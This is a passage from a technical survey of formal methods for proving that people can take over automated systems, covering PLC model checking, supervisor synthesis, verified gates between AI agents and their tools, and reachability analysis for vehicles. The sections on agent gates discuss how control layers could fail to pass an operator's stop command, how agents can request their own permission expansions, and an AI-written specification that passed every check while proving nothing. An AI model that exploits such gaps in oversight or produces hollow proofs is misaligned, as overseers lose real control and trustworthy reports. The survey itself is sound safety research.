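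In the first case, operators are allowed to disconnect only one of three redundant subsystems at a time, for testing or maintenance. An operator turns on switch 1, then turns it off in the same cycle as turning on switch 2, and later changes from switch 2 to switch 3 in the same way. The logic never registers more than one active switch, yet all three subsystems end up disconnected. In the second case, each channel should block the others, but the blocking signal arrives one cycle late, so operators who turn several switches in the same cycle can disconnect all the corresponding channels.

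When a requirement fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, usually a run that lists the value of every signal in each cycle. For the ON and STOP inputs, two cycles are enough:

| Signal | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ON | true | false |
| STOP | true | false |
| Output of the OR gate | true | true |
| ACTIVE | true | true, but should be false |

The function switches off when the output of the OR gate changes from false to true. STOP has already made the output true, and the end of the ON signal keeps it true, so the memory has no change to respond to.

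These three failures concern whether a command or an interlock has its intended effect. A path may still exist, since switching ON on and off again, without STOP, should deactivate the function. The last two cases in the table are more serious for governance reachability because they violate the path property for a particular signal. After a rapid series of contrary commands from the operator, no action by the operator or the plant can ever turn DONE off again. Pakonen's page cites a 2026 conference paper for this case. Neither signal represents human control, but checking the same formula would reveal a manual mode that operators could no longer reach.

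Proving the path property is harder, as Buzhinsky and Pakonen (2019) found in *Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions*. They modelled a partly fictitious reactor protection system based on published plans for a US version of the EPR, a pressurised water reactor. The protection system has four redundant divisions, and the model lets the signals in one division fail in any combination. Among other requirements, they checked that certain outputs could always still take different values.

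The model checker NuSMV proved these requirements for every model without communication delays, even with a failed division. With delays, many of the checks did not finish within ten minutes, and allowing an hour did not help. Buzhinsky and Pakonen could still test requirements about single runs with bounded model checking, which looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length, here 21 cycles. They could not test the path property this way, because a single run cannot refute it.

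Even the successful proofs let the inputs vary freely, as in the Dow models. They therefore show that the logic allows certain outputs, but not that an operator can produce them or that the reactor will reach a safe state.

### Overrides and access keys at CERN and ITER

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed PLCverif to make such checks easier for PLC programmers. It translates a program into a form that existing model checkers accept. Engineers can state a requirement by filling in a sentence template or by adding an assertion, a condition that must be true whenever the program reaches a certain line.

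In *Applying Model Checking to Critical PLC Applications*, Fernández, Darvas and colleagues used PLCverif to check software for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Operators sometimes have to override a protective interlock remotely, for example during maintenance. To prevent accidental overrides, the control-room software and the PLC must complete three message exchanges in the right order and within a time limit. The program had about 1,500 lines and more than 150 variables.

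In some counterexamples, the PLC accepted an override even though messages had arrived in the wrong order. In others, the control-room side requested an abort but the PLC carried out the operation anyway. If this happened in practice, a person who withdrew a command would be unable to stop its effect. But the model left out the safeguards in the control-room software, and when the paper appeared in 2017, the developers had not yet decided which counterexamples were real faults.

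The team also wrote a requirement that an override could never succeed, expecting it to fail. The counterexample was a run in which an override succeeded. This method quickly shows that a command can work at least once, but not that it always remains available.

Another CERN team, Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, checked the system that keeps people away from the beam of the SPS accelerator. One function reads 115 words of 16 bits each and 6 single bits, which gives

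$$2^{16\times115+6}=2^{1846}\approx5\times10^{555}$$

combinations. PLCverif confirmed all 16 versions of a requirement, one for each chain of safety equipment, in 41 seconds. The number of combinations alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A program with simple logic can be easy to check despite having many inputs, although other functions in the same system did cause state explosion.

A second function controls when operators can take access keys from a panel. The check found that the function's conditions for releasing one key left out some variables, and the programmers corrected this before the system went into service. Like the ITER checks, this one tested whether a command has the right effect under the right conditions.

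### A robot that stops and resumes

In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues set out to prove that a work cell had a path to a safe state. In the cell, a robot arm carries parts between an operator's workbench and a spot welder. They used software to search many possible safety controllers for one that met their requirements, rather than checking a finished program.

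When a sensor detects a hazard, such as a person close to the welder, the controller can stop the machines, slow the arm down or switch it to hand guidance, in which the operator moves it directly. After the person leaves, the controller can restart the work. For each hazard $h$, one requirement has the form

$$\mathsf{AG}\big(h\rightarrow\mathbb{P}_{>p}(\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{mitigated}_h)\big).$$

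Whenever the controller detects a hazard, the probability that it deals with the hazard must be greater than $p$. A second requirement is that the system must then be able to return to normal work. Neither requirement includes hand guidance, a state in which a human controls the robot. The controller could satisfy both by stopping the robot and later restarting it, without ever letting the operator direct it.

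The largest model had about 22,000 states, far fewer than the nuclear models. The researchers estimated many of its probabilities themselves, assuming, for example, that the range finder misses 5% of the people who enter the cell. In a version with three hazards, the average probability of avoiding an accident from a hazardous state rose from 87% without a safety controller to 97% with one. From the worst state, the probability was 63% with or without the controller.

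Gleirscher and colleagues then ran the controller in a detailed simulation of the cell, where it passed all 100 tests with one operator. In a separate test, a second operator walked up to the welder while the first was reaching across the workbench. The controller did not react to the second person, and the welder stayed on. The model included only one operator, so the proof did not cover this situation.

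### Which tools can check for a path

Some widely used tools cannot express the path property, however small the model.

| Tool | Can it check $\mathsf{AG}\,\mathsf{EF}\,\mathit{human}$? | A related check |
|---|---|---|
| NuSMV | Yes, because it accepts CTL | Whether every run meets a requirement |
| PLCverif | Not as an assertion; possible in principle through a model checker that accepts CTL, such as nuXmv | Whether a condition holds each time the program reaches a certain line |
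| UPPAAL | Not with its standard queries | Whether pressing stop always leads to human control before a deadline |
| TLC | Not directly | The stronger condition in Lamport's method |

UPPAAL checks models that contain clocks. Its standard queries can test whether some path leads from the initial state to human control, but not whether such a path exists from every reachable state. TLC checks specifications written in TLA+, whose formulas describe single runs and so cannot express this property either. An engineer can still check it by exporting the state graph TLC builds and using another program to search backwards from the states under human control.

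This limitation matters less for bounded-time control, which engineers can check run by run. UPPAAL is well suited to deadlines such as "the operator has control within ten seconds of pressing stop". NuSMV has no built-in clocks, so engineers have to count time in steps. A timer that counts from 0 to 50 steps has 51 possible values and can multiply the number of states by 51.

### The model, the faults and the written requirement

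Engineers cannot always see all the code they want to check. *Working Together for Safer Systems* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues) describes a project in which CERN helped GSI, a German research centre, check the access system for a new accelerator. The program used built-in Siemens functions, including one for emergency stops, whose inner workings the company keeps secret. The team ran simulations to see how these functions behaved, then wrote its own models of them. Any proof that involves the emergency stop therefore depends on how closely the team's model matches the real function.

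The results also depend on which faults and operator actions the model allows. In one of Pakonen's cases, the logic locks a railway point, the movable track that directs trains. The PLC goes offline while the point is locked at end B, and a maintenance worker moves the point to end A by hand. When the PLC restarts, conflicting requests are active and its memory still records the point at B. The point then stays locked even after the conflict ends. The model checker could find this failure only because the model included a PLC going offline and someone moving the point by hand. Similarly, assuming that nobody operates two switches in one cycle would have hidden both switch failures in the nuclear cases.

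Buzhinsky and Pakonen had to limit the faults they considered to keep the checks manageable. They left out common-cause failures, in which one event disables several redundant parts at once. This omission is significant for a claim about human control because the same event might disable both the automatic system and the operator's means of overriding it.

The written requirement can be wrong too. For one program at GSI, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues found 26 disagreements between the specification and the code. Eight were programming errors. In nine, the code did what the safety engineers wanted and the specification was wrong. The other nine were smaller mistakes in the documents, such as wrong variable names or missing cases. A requirement about human control could be wrong in a similar way. If an engineer defines *human* as "the manual-mode variable is true", a model checker will accept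 a state in which the panel displays "manual" but the machine does not respond to the operator's commands.

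## Machine-checked proofs and controllers built to keep the path open

When a model checker finds a fault, someone has to redesign the program and run the check again. Supervisor synthesis, whose theory Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s, avoids this by computing the controller. Engineers describe what the machine can do and what they require of it, and an algorithm works out which events the controller must block.

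### Computing a supervisor

The algorithm treats controllable events, which the supervisor can disable, differently from uncontrollable ones. For example, a supervisor may be able to stop a cart from entering a lift but not stop the doors from closing behind it.

Suppose a warehouse cart starts at a dock, where a person drives it, and drives itself everywhere else. The designer marks the state Dock, the only one under human control, and forbids the state Collision.

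| State | Controllable events | Uncontrollable events |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Dispatch → Aisle | none |
| Aisle | Move goods → Aisle; Return → Dock; Take ramp → Ramp; Enter lift → Lift | none |
| Ramp | Drive off → Aisle | Slip → Collision |
| Lift | Back out → Aisle | Doors close → Cellar |
| Cellar | Take ramp → Ramp | none |
| Collision | none | none |

The algorithm is a loop:

1. Remove the forbidden states.
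2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, and repeat until there are no more.
3. Remove every state that can no longer reach a marked state through the states that are left.
4. If step 3 removed anything, go back to step 2.

Step 1 removes Collision. Step 2 removes Ramp, because the supervisor cannot stop the cart from slipping. The ramp was the only way out of the cellar, so step 3 removes Cellar. Step 2 then runs again and removes Lift, because the doors may close, which would take the cart down to the cellar. Dock and Aisle remain, and the supervisor keeps the cart within them by disabling "take ramp" and "enter lift" in the aisle. If the loop had removed Dock, where the cart starts, no supervisor could have met the requirements.

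A supervisor that never dispatched the cart would also be safe and nonblocking, but it would be useless. The loop removes a state only if every supervisor that meets the requirements must keep the cart out of it. The result is therefore the least restrictive supervisor, which allows everything that any correct supervisor allows.

*A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* points out that what counts as least restrictive depends on the requirements. Its algorithm handles only the forbidden states and leaves out nonblocking. Applied to the cart, it would close both entrances to the ramp and leave the lift open, so the cart could go down to the cellar and never come back. Without a supervisor, the cart could have tried the ramp, so the safety rule creates the trap, which only step 3 detects.

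The paper's algorithm has an advantage for programs with many variables because it adds conditions to events instead of listing states. In the paper's example, an uncontrollable event moves the system from one location to a forbidden one if $y=2$ and $x>2$. The algorithm lets the system enter the first location only with values that make that move impossible.

The choice of marked states matters just as much. If the warehouse stationed a person with a control panel in the cellar, Cellar would become a marked state and the loop would keep both Cellar and Lift. The cart could then get stuck in the cellar permanently, but someone there would be in control of it.

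### Disabling an event is not forcing one

The supervised cart has the path property, since it can always return to the dock from the aisle. But an event is "controllable" only in the sense that the supervisor can prevent it. Nothing makes the cart return, so it could keep moving goods forever. The supervisor could disable "move goods" too, leaving "return" as the only possible event, but the classical theory doesn't require a possible event to happen.

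An emergency stop, by contrast, forces an event. When someone presses it, the stop happens before the machine's next action. Engineers have to include such events in the model to prove that control is enforceable.

Forcing can also make a supervisor less restrictive. If someone could force the cart to back out of the lift before the doors closed, step 2 would no longer have to remove Lift. This works only if the command takes effect before the doors close and someone knows that the cart is in the lift.

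### What a machine-checked proof covers

Synthesis and model checking explore a model automatically. When a system has too many states for that, or infinitely many, people can write a proof and have a computer check it. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, describes a formal proof as one written in a language that a program can check. Such programs are often called proof assistants, and they include Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle. Related tools such as Dafny let programmers write requirements into the code, and the tool then finds much of the proof automatically.

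The checker removes the need to trust whoever wrote the proof, but people still have to trust the checker's core, the compiler that turns verified code into a running program, and the hardware. They also have to judge whether the theorem states what they wanted. Engineers call all of this the trusted base.

The established example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls their access to memory and devices. McCann (2026) writes in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* that seL4's developers tested a specification against the kernel's C code as a step towards full verification. The seL4 proof does not cover hardware faults, and Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, consider this exclusion standard for formal verification. They contrast verified software with ordinary sandboxes, which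 depend on an unverified operating system. For example, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain extra privileges went unnoticed for nearly a decade.

A verified kernel could help people keep control of an AI agent by preventing the agent's program from overwriting the program that handles the stop button. But this would not guarantee that a stop command ever reaches the handler.

Proofs like this have been expensive. Jane Street, a trading firm that for decades thought formal methods were mostly not worth the cost, calls seL4 "a profound achievement" but also a great example of how high the costs are. AI is now lowering them. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of work by Tobias Philipp, describes a coding agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software. An automatic prover established 49,280 separate conditions for that code. Supervising the agent cost roughly 20 to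 40 times less than verifying the code by hand, but the proofs missed several critical defects. Cheaper proofs make it more practical to verify a system's controls, though someone still has to decide which properties to prove.

### Proofs about the gate between an AI agent and its tools

Nobody can yet prove much about what a large AI model will do, so several recent projects instead prove properties of ordinary software that sits between the model and its tools. The model proposes an action, such as sending a payment, and this software, called the gate, either carries it out or refuses.

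Moon and Varshney used Dafny to verify the gate of PocketFlow, a small framework for running AI agents. The gate lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. They represent the AI as a procedure with no body, so the proof has to hold for every action the procedure could return, however capable or deceptive the model is.

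The proof assumes that the agent can affect the world only through the gate. The protection it offers also depends on how limited the approved tools are. If one of them runs any command the agent types, the gate can check that the tool is on the list but not that the command is harmless.

Moon and Varshney used AI models to write the specifications, and in one experiment a proof succeeded without establishing anything. They gave the AI a template for the safety requirement that did not match the agent they were verifying. When the AI could also see the agent's source code, it left a field in the template unused. Because the requirement covered only what that field recorded, it was trivially true. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of the project's quality checks. Similarly, a proof that "every stop command takes effect" would succeed in a model where nobody can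 issue one.

#### McCann's proofs in Rocq

McCann's development is much larger, with about 12,000 lines of Rocq in 36 modules and 454 theorems, all proved. It models Mashin, a system for running AI workflows in which programs can only request actions. For each request, the gate runs four checks, performs the action if they pass, and then completes three more steps, including recording what happened. The gate examines the request and not the program behind it, so the proofs avoid Rice's theorem, which limits what algorithms can decide about programs.

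The main theorem states that every program run through the gate satisfies a property called `gov_safe`. A check turns on a yes-or-no flag, and any input or output while the flag is off violates the property.

A program that ran one check, was refused and acted anyway would satisfy `gov_safe`, because a check turns the flag on whatever its answer, and performing an action does not turn it off. Mashin's gate is stricter than the property requires. It wraps every action in its own checks, and a separate theorem establishes that a denied request produces no input or output.

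Neither theorem guarantees that anything useful happens. In the model, a denied request sends the program into an endless loop, which counts as safe because the program never acts. If an operator's command to take over had to pass through the same gate, the gate could deny it and leave the program looping forever, and both theorems would still hold. Another theorem does concern reachability, and shows that if a program reaches a goal without the gate, the goal's value also exists with the gate. But the goal is the program's own and need not be a state under human control.

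McCann also tested the software against the specification with more than 70,000 random inputs. On the 188th, the software refused a command that the specification allowed, because a permission was missing from an internal list. After McCann fixed this bug, the tests found no more disagreements. The bug was harmless for safety because it let nothing past the gate. For human control, however, a wrongful refusal could be as serious as a bypass if the refused command came from someone trying to stop the system. It is also unclear how much of the real system the tests covered. McCann describes them as comparisons with the deployed software, but lists as a limitation that they used a reference interpreter and not the deployed software directly.

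#### Soni's release gates

Soni's *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses exhaustive checking instead of a proof assistant. The system, Antahkarana, runs AI agents that can change their own policies. To be released, each version must pass tests that Soni wrote before adding its new features. The system's central rule is that no action reaches a tool without a single-use token, which a component called the control ring issues only after approving that action.

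All 291 reachable states in the model of this core satisfy the rule. Separate models of the system's memory and of its tool-using agent have 273 reachable states each. Soni also checks deliberately broken versions of the core to make sure that the check can fail. In these, the checker found ways to bypass the ring in 4 steps, reuse a token in 5, and act after a supervisor's stop command in 8. Anyone checking the path property could run the same kind of test by deleting the way out of one state and seeing whether the checker detects it.

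Under another of Soni's rules, which relates more closely to human control, an agent takes no action in any time step after a supervisor's command to pause or kill it "lands". The rule applies only once the command arrives, so it would still hold in a system where the command never arrived.

A further rule lets the system tighten its own policy without approval, but only a person can approve loosening it. This limits harm, but in Soni's design people's actions also go through the control ring, so a new restriction could block a kind of action that an operator needs to take over, without breaking the rule about tokens. The operator would then depend on still being able to approve a looser policy. Soni's checks do not rule this out. They also leave out the learned component that scores each action's risk, and Soni acknowledges that all the results so far are self-graded.

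#### NVIDIA's permission checks

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* runs each agent in a sandbox and checks its network requests outside the agent's own process. A tool called the Policy Prover examines the permissions themselves using Z3, an SMT solver (a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist). The original version, described in a developer's note for OpenShell (2026), checked whether a policy allowed data to leave the sandbox and whether it allowed the agent to write data when its owner had intended read-only access.

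A later feasibility study for OpenShell compares a proposed policy with the most that an operator is willing to allow. An action $x$ specifies details such as the program, the server and the type of request. The solver looks for

$$\exists x:\ \mathit{proposed}(x)\wedge\neg\,\mathit{maximum}(x),$$

an action that the proposed policy allows and the maximum does not. If there is none, the proposal stays within the limit. If there is one, the solver returns it, and a reviewer can see exactly what the agent would gain.

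Agents can propose such changes themselves. zredlined (2026), a developer on the project, describes how an agent whose request has been refused can ask for a narrow new permission. If the prover finds no new problem, the system approves the change in about a second. Otherwise, the change waits for a person to review it. The system could therefore approve a change that causes a problem the prover doesn't model, without anyone reviewing it. The *OpenShell Policy Prover (OPP) roadmap* lists several agents working across separate sandboxes as something still to add.

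Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a similar tool that can check whether a rewritten rule is equivalent to the original. These tools establish facts about what a policy permits an agent to do. The same technique could test whether a policy leaves room for people, by looking for a case in which it refuses an operator's stop command:

$$\exists x:\ \mathit{stop}(x)\wedge\neg\,\mathit{proposed}(x).$$

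If there is no such case, the policy never blocks a stop command. Whether the agent then stops is a separate matter.

### Approvals that are out of date when the action runs

Many systems keep people in control by asking them to approve risky actions. But an approval given at noon may no longer make sense when the action runs an hour later.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, and both requests pass the check because each is within the limit on its own. If both transfers go through, the team has spent 11. A person's approval can go wrong in the same way, because another transfer can use up the last credit while they are deciding.

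In one of Peng and Wu's experiments, 256 requests competed for a budget that could cover 50 transfers. When the system only checked the budget before each transfer, an average of 79 went through. Cedar, an existing policy engine, let through about 81 when it received current spending along with each request. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, allowed exactly 50, because it prevents the relevant part of the budget from changing between the check and the transfer.

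Doing this while a person is deciding is harder. Locking the whole system preserves the approval but stops all other work. Checking the budget again after the person decides lets other work continue, but in one experiment other transfers used up the budget first and every pending approval failed. Reserving the money when the request goes to the person avoids both problems, although the reservations slowed other work in busy systems.

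Peng and Wu prove that their method always gives the same results as handling the requests one at a time in some order. The theorem assumes that the databases report their contents correctly and that every change goes through MasuGate. If an administrator edited the budget directly, the guarantee would no longer apply.

Other recent designs also tie approvals closely to circumstances:

- In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a person's confirmation is valid once, for one exact proposal and one version of the system's state.
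- Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, check each protected action again at the moment it takes effect, so that an agent cannot gain new authority by setting itself new subgoals. Their model has 340 states.
- *Agenra* (2026) uses up the approval before the tool runs, with a gate written in Lean. It checks that an approval exists, but not whether the person judged correctly.
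- *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) contains Lean proofs about permissions that expire. They assume that permissions come from an honest source, and do not show that the approval service keeps correct records or that the system recovers properly from a crash.

These measures bring the system closer to the definition of a human-controlled state, because an action triggered by an outdated approval is no longer what the person decided. But a gate that rechecks everything can also block an action a person has just approved.

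Stop commands need different treatment from approvals. If a stop command were valid for only one version of the state, it could fail because the agent did something else before the person pressed the button. A stop command should work in whatever state the system is in when the command arrives, and it should not have to compete for a budget.

### What it would take to prove that a person can take over

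Most of these results prove a safety property, that no action bypasses the gate. A gate that refused every request, including those from its operators, would satisfy it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) lets an agent's tool call run only if the agent supplies a proof with it, and is explicit that this preserves safety even if the task fails. If handing control to a person were one of those calls, an agent that couldn't find the proof couldn't hand over control.

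Bounded-time control requires something more like

$$\mathsf{AG}\big(\mathit{stop}\rightarrow\mathsf{AF}^{\le d+g+a}\,\mathit{human}\big),$$

where *stop* means that a person has just issued the command, $d$ is the longest time it can take to arrive, $g$ the longest the gate can take to process it, and $a$ the longest the machine or tool can take to obey. People must also be able to issue the command in every reachable state, or the formula could be true simply because nobody ever can.

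The limit $g$ requires a live gate, one that keeps responding. Moon and Varshney's model partly meets this requirement by assuming that the gate has a next step for every action in every state, but that step may be a refusal, and the model leaves out timing. In McCann's model, the endless loop after a denial would have to become a step that hands control to a person. If operators' commands pass through the same gate as the agent's, a crash of the gate would block both. A separate channel for operators would avoid this, but engineers would then have to prove that the agent cannot use or block it.

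No proof about the gate can show that a command arrives over a broken network. Engineers can partly address this problem with a watchdog that lets the agent act only while regular signals from the operator keep arriving. "No action more than ten seconds after the last signal" is a safety property, so they could prove it with the methods above. If the connection fails, the agent stops within ten seconds, but nobody has control until the connection returns or someone reaches a local panel.

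The limit $a$ depends on the systems beyond the gate. For example, a valve can jam, or a payment service may already have sent the money. *LEANGUARD* records each call before it runs, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use action while its outcome is unknown. An operator who has just taken over can use the record to see which actions may still be under way, but the gate cannot cancel them.

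## Reachable sets for vehicles, robots and neural-network controllers

How long a machine takes to stop after a stop command can depend on what it was doing when the command arrived. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop from a speed of 10 m/s and 40 metres from 20 m/s. Speed and position vary continuously, so engineers can't list every state in a table like the one for the warehouse cart, and instead compute whole regions of states.

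### Braking in time

Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle at distance $D$. Someone or something notices, takes $t$ seconds to react while the speed stays constant, and then brakes at rate $a$. The car stops in time if

$$D\ \ge\ vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With $a=5$ m/s², an automatic system that reacts in half a second and a remote operator who takes two seconds need these distances:

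| Speed | Braking alone | Automatic system (0.5 s) | Remote operator (2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 15 m | 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m | 80 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 105 m | 150 m |

At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the obstacle, the automatic system can still stop the car but the operator cannot. Whether a person can always stop the car therefore depends on the distance its controller keeps from obstacles, which must be at least 80 metres at 20 m/s.

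### The reach-avoid set

Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, give a general definition of the states from which a vehicle can still get somewhere safely. The state $x$ changes according to an equation of motion, $\dot x=f(x,t,u,w)$, where $u$ is the control and $w$ a disturbance such as wind. Let $G$ be the target and $C$ the states the vehicle may pass through. In slightly simplified notation, the reach-avoid set for a deadline $T$ is

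$$\mathcal R=\{x:\ \exists u\ \forall w\ \exists s\le T:\ \xi(s)\in G\ \text{ and }\ \xi(\tau)\in C\text{ for all }\tau\le s\},$$

where $\xi$ is the path from $x$ under that control and disturbance. In words, some control brings the vehicle to the target by the deadline, without leaving the permitted states on the way, whatever the disturbance does. Read literally, the formula asks for one control signal, fixed in advance, that works against every disturbance. Numerical methods usually let the control respond to the vehicle's current state, which can make the set larger.

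If $G$ contains the human-controlled states and the person's plan supplies $u$, this is bounded-time control with an added safety requirement. People can then always regain control exactly when every reachable state lies in $\mathcal R$. If $G$ is instead the set of states in which the car is stationary, the same calculation shows only that the car can reach a safe state.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, includes a case study of a drone that inspects underground mines. Satellite navigation does not work there and the radio signal can fail, so engineers gave the drone an automatic return in which it retraces its path and lands. The choice of target matters because landing on the spot might also be safe, but it could leave the drone somewhere its operators can neither contact nor reach. The return also depends on the battery's charge, so the state has to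 include it. Even with a clear tunnel behind it, a drone is outside the reach-avoid set if it no longer has the energy to fly back.

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi methods compute the set by assigning every state a value that is negative exactly when the state is in the set. For the car, ignoring reaction time, a suitable value is $v^2/(2a)-D$, the stopping distance under full braking minus the distance available. At 20 m/s it is −20 with 60 metres to go and +10 with 30 metres to go. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) adds to this theory and cites a 2005 formulation as a game by Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin and a 2011 treatment of reach-avoid games by Margellos and Lygeros.

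For most vehicles there is no such simple formula, and a program works backwards on a grid. Let $h_G$ be a function that is negative inside the target and $h_C$ one that is negative in the permitted states. The program starts with $V_0=\max\{h_G,h_C\}$ and repeats

$$V_{k+1}(x)=\max\Big\{h_C(x),\ \min\big\{h_G(x),\ \min_u\max_w V_k(x')\big\}\Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the state one short time step later. The inner part picks the best control against the worst disturbance. The outer maximum makes the value positive wherever the vehicle is already outside the permitted states. This is the same backward search as for the machine with the stop button, with a grid point in place of each state.

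The grid is also the main difficulty. With 100 points for each quantity, the car's speed and distance need $100^2=10^4$ cells. A vehicle with six quantities needs $100^6=10^{12}$. Storing one four-byte number per cell takes 4 terabytes, and a computer that updated a billion cells per second would need about 17 minutes for each time step, or more than four days for 400 steps. A common model of a quadrotor drone has twelve quantities (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation) and needs $10^{24}$ cells. A coarser grid takes less memory and time but can misplace the edge of the set, where accuracy matters most.

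*Contract2Reach* (2026) proposes a method for reachability problems with many dimensions, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a robot's own graphics processor. Some researchers train a neural network to approximate the value, which avoids the grid, but someone then has to verify the network.

Choi and colleagues used reachability to screen a person's orders to a small quadrotor. A language model translates the order into a formal requirement, and a program splits the requirement into parts and computes the set of states from which the drone could fulfil each one. If the drone's starting state is outside even one of these sets, the system rejects the mission and explains which part is impossible. In one simulated test, they gave an impossible mission to three language models that are now far from the state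 of the art. ChatGPT-4o judged it feasible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 did not reach a clear answer. The reachability filter rejected the mission each time.

The filter may reject a mission that the drone could fly, because some of the ways it splits a requirement make the requirement stricter. It may also accept a mission that the drone could not fly, because it checks the parts separately, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that each part can be feasible when the combination is not. The same problem arose with the drone that could always restore its radio link and could always return to accepting commands, but could never do both at once.

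### Barrier functions

An engineer who has a formula for the edge of the safe region can enforce it without a grid. A control barrier function $b(x)$ is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. The controller may do anything that satisfies

$$\dot b\ \ge\ -\alpha\, b,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. It follows that $b(t)\ge b(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so $b$ never becomes negative if it did not start that way.

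For the car, take $b=D-v^2/(2a)$, the distance to spare after full braking. If $u$ is the braking rate, then $\dot b=-v+vu/a$, and the condition becomes

$$u\ \ge\ a\left(1-\frac{\alpha b}{v}\right).$$

With $v=20$ m/s, $a=5$ m/s² and $\alpha=0.5$ per second, this gives:

| Distance to obstacle | Distance to spare | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | accelerating at up to 2.5 m/s² |
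| 80 m | 40 m | constant speed, no acceleration |
| 60 m | 20 m | braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | full braking only |

A filter checks each command against this limit and replaces any that violates it with the nearest permitted one. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* applied a filter of this kind to a pilot's commands in F-16 flights. If a remote operator orders the car to accelerate at 60 metres, the filter makes it brake instead, so the human has only partial control near the edge.

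Staying inside a region is also only avoidance, not recovery, since a drone could do it by circling forever. The car's region is more useful because it includes only states from which full braking stops the car in time.

### Keeping a stopping manoeuvre in reserve

A predictive safety filter does not need a formula for the region. At every step, it tries to plan a complete manoeuvre that begins with the controller's proposed command and ends in a safe stop. If it finds one, it carries out the command and stores the rest of the plan. If it doesn't, it carries out the plan it stored at the previous step.

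Suppose the filter runs every half second, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 52 metres from the obstacle. The controller proposes keeping the same speed. The car would travel 10 metres before the next check, leaving 42, and full braking needs 40, so the filter accepts the proposal and stores a plan to brake fully after that step. Half a second later, the controller proposes the same speed again. This would leave only 32 metres, which is too short to stop, so the filter brakes fully and the car stops 2 metres from the obstacle.

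If there is a valid plan now, the rest of that plan will still be valid at the next step, so the filter always has a fallback. This holds even if the planner crashes or runs out of time, provided that the stored plan is still available and another component can execute it. But the car needs a valid plan before it sets off, and each plan must allow for every possible disturbance. If a pedestrian steps into the road 30 metres ahead, the stored plan becomes invalid unless the planner had allowed for that possibility.

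### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance applies the same idea to an unverified controller. That controller operates the system most of the time while a monitor checks the state, and a simple verified backup takes over while it can still keep the system safe. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends such architectures for protecting a system from components that are hard to analyse, including neural networks.

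The difficulty is deciding when to switch. Let $K$ be the set of states from which the backup certainly succeeds. Switching when the system leaves $K$ would be too late. Let $\tau$ be the time between two checks plus the time the backup needs to take effect, and let $\mathrm{Reach}_\tau(x)$ be every state the system could get into within that time, whatever the unverified controller does. The monitor lets that controller continue only if

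$$\mathrm{Reach}_\tau(x)\subseteq K.$$

After a successful check, the system is still in $K$ when the next check happens. If that check fails, the backup takes effect within $\tau$ of the last successful check, so the system is still in $K$ at that point.

For the car, the worst thing the controller can do is accelerate as hard as possible, at $p$ m/s². If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to $e$ metres, the car may continue only while the measured distance is at least

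$$e+v\tau+\tfrac12p\tau^2+\frac{(v+p\tau)^2}{2a}.$$

Checks every 0.1 seconds and a 0.4-second brake delay make $\tau$ 0.5 seconds. With $v=20$, $p=2$, $a=5$ and $e=1$, the limit is then about 55.4 metres. If the backup is a person and $\tau$ is 2 seconds, the limit rises to 102.6 metres. This is well above the 80 metres in the first table because the car may speed up while the person reacts.

People have to trust the monitor, the sensors, the switch, the backup and the numbers in the formula, but not the unverified controller, which could be a neural network or even malicious code as long as it cannot interfere with the monitor or the brakes. For example, if ice limited braking to 2 m/s², the car would need 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and a monitor set for 5 m/s² would switch far too late.

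The case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* illustrate how hard it is to get the model right. An underwater vehicle that follows pipes faces ocean currents and dynamics that its designers only partly know, so the team used reachability calculations during the mission to account for uncertainty about the environment. For a robot arm that grasps space debris, monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced. The experiments also showed that requirements that seemed to be met in simulation could conflict with the limits of the physical hardware.

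### Bounds on a neural network

Engineers sometimes need to know what the unverified controller will do, for example to show that the backup will rarely have to act. If the controller is a neural network, they can compute bounds on its output that hold for every input in a region.

Take a tiny network that chooses a braking rate from speed $v$ and distance $D$. It has two neurons and one output:

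$$n_1=\max(0,\ v-0.2D),\quad n_2=\max(0,\ v-0.4D),\quad u=\tfrac12(n_1-n_2).$$

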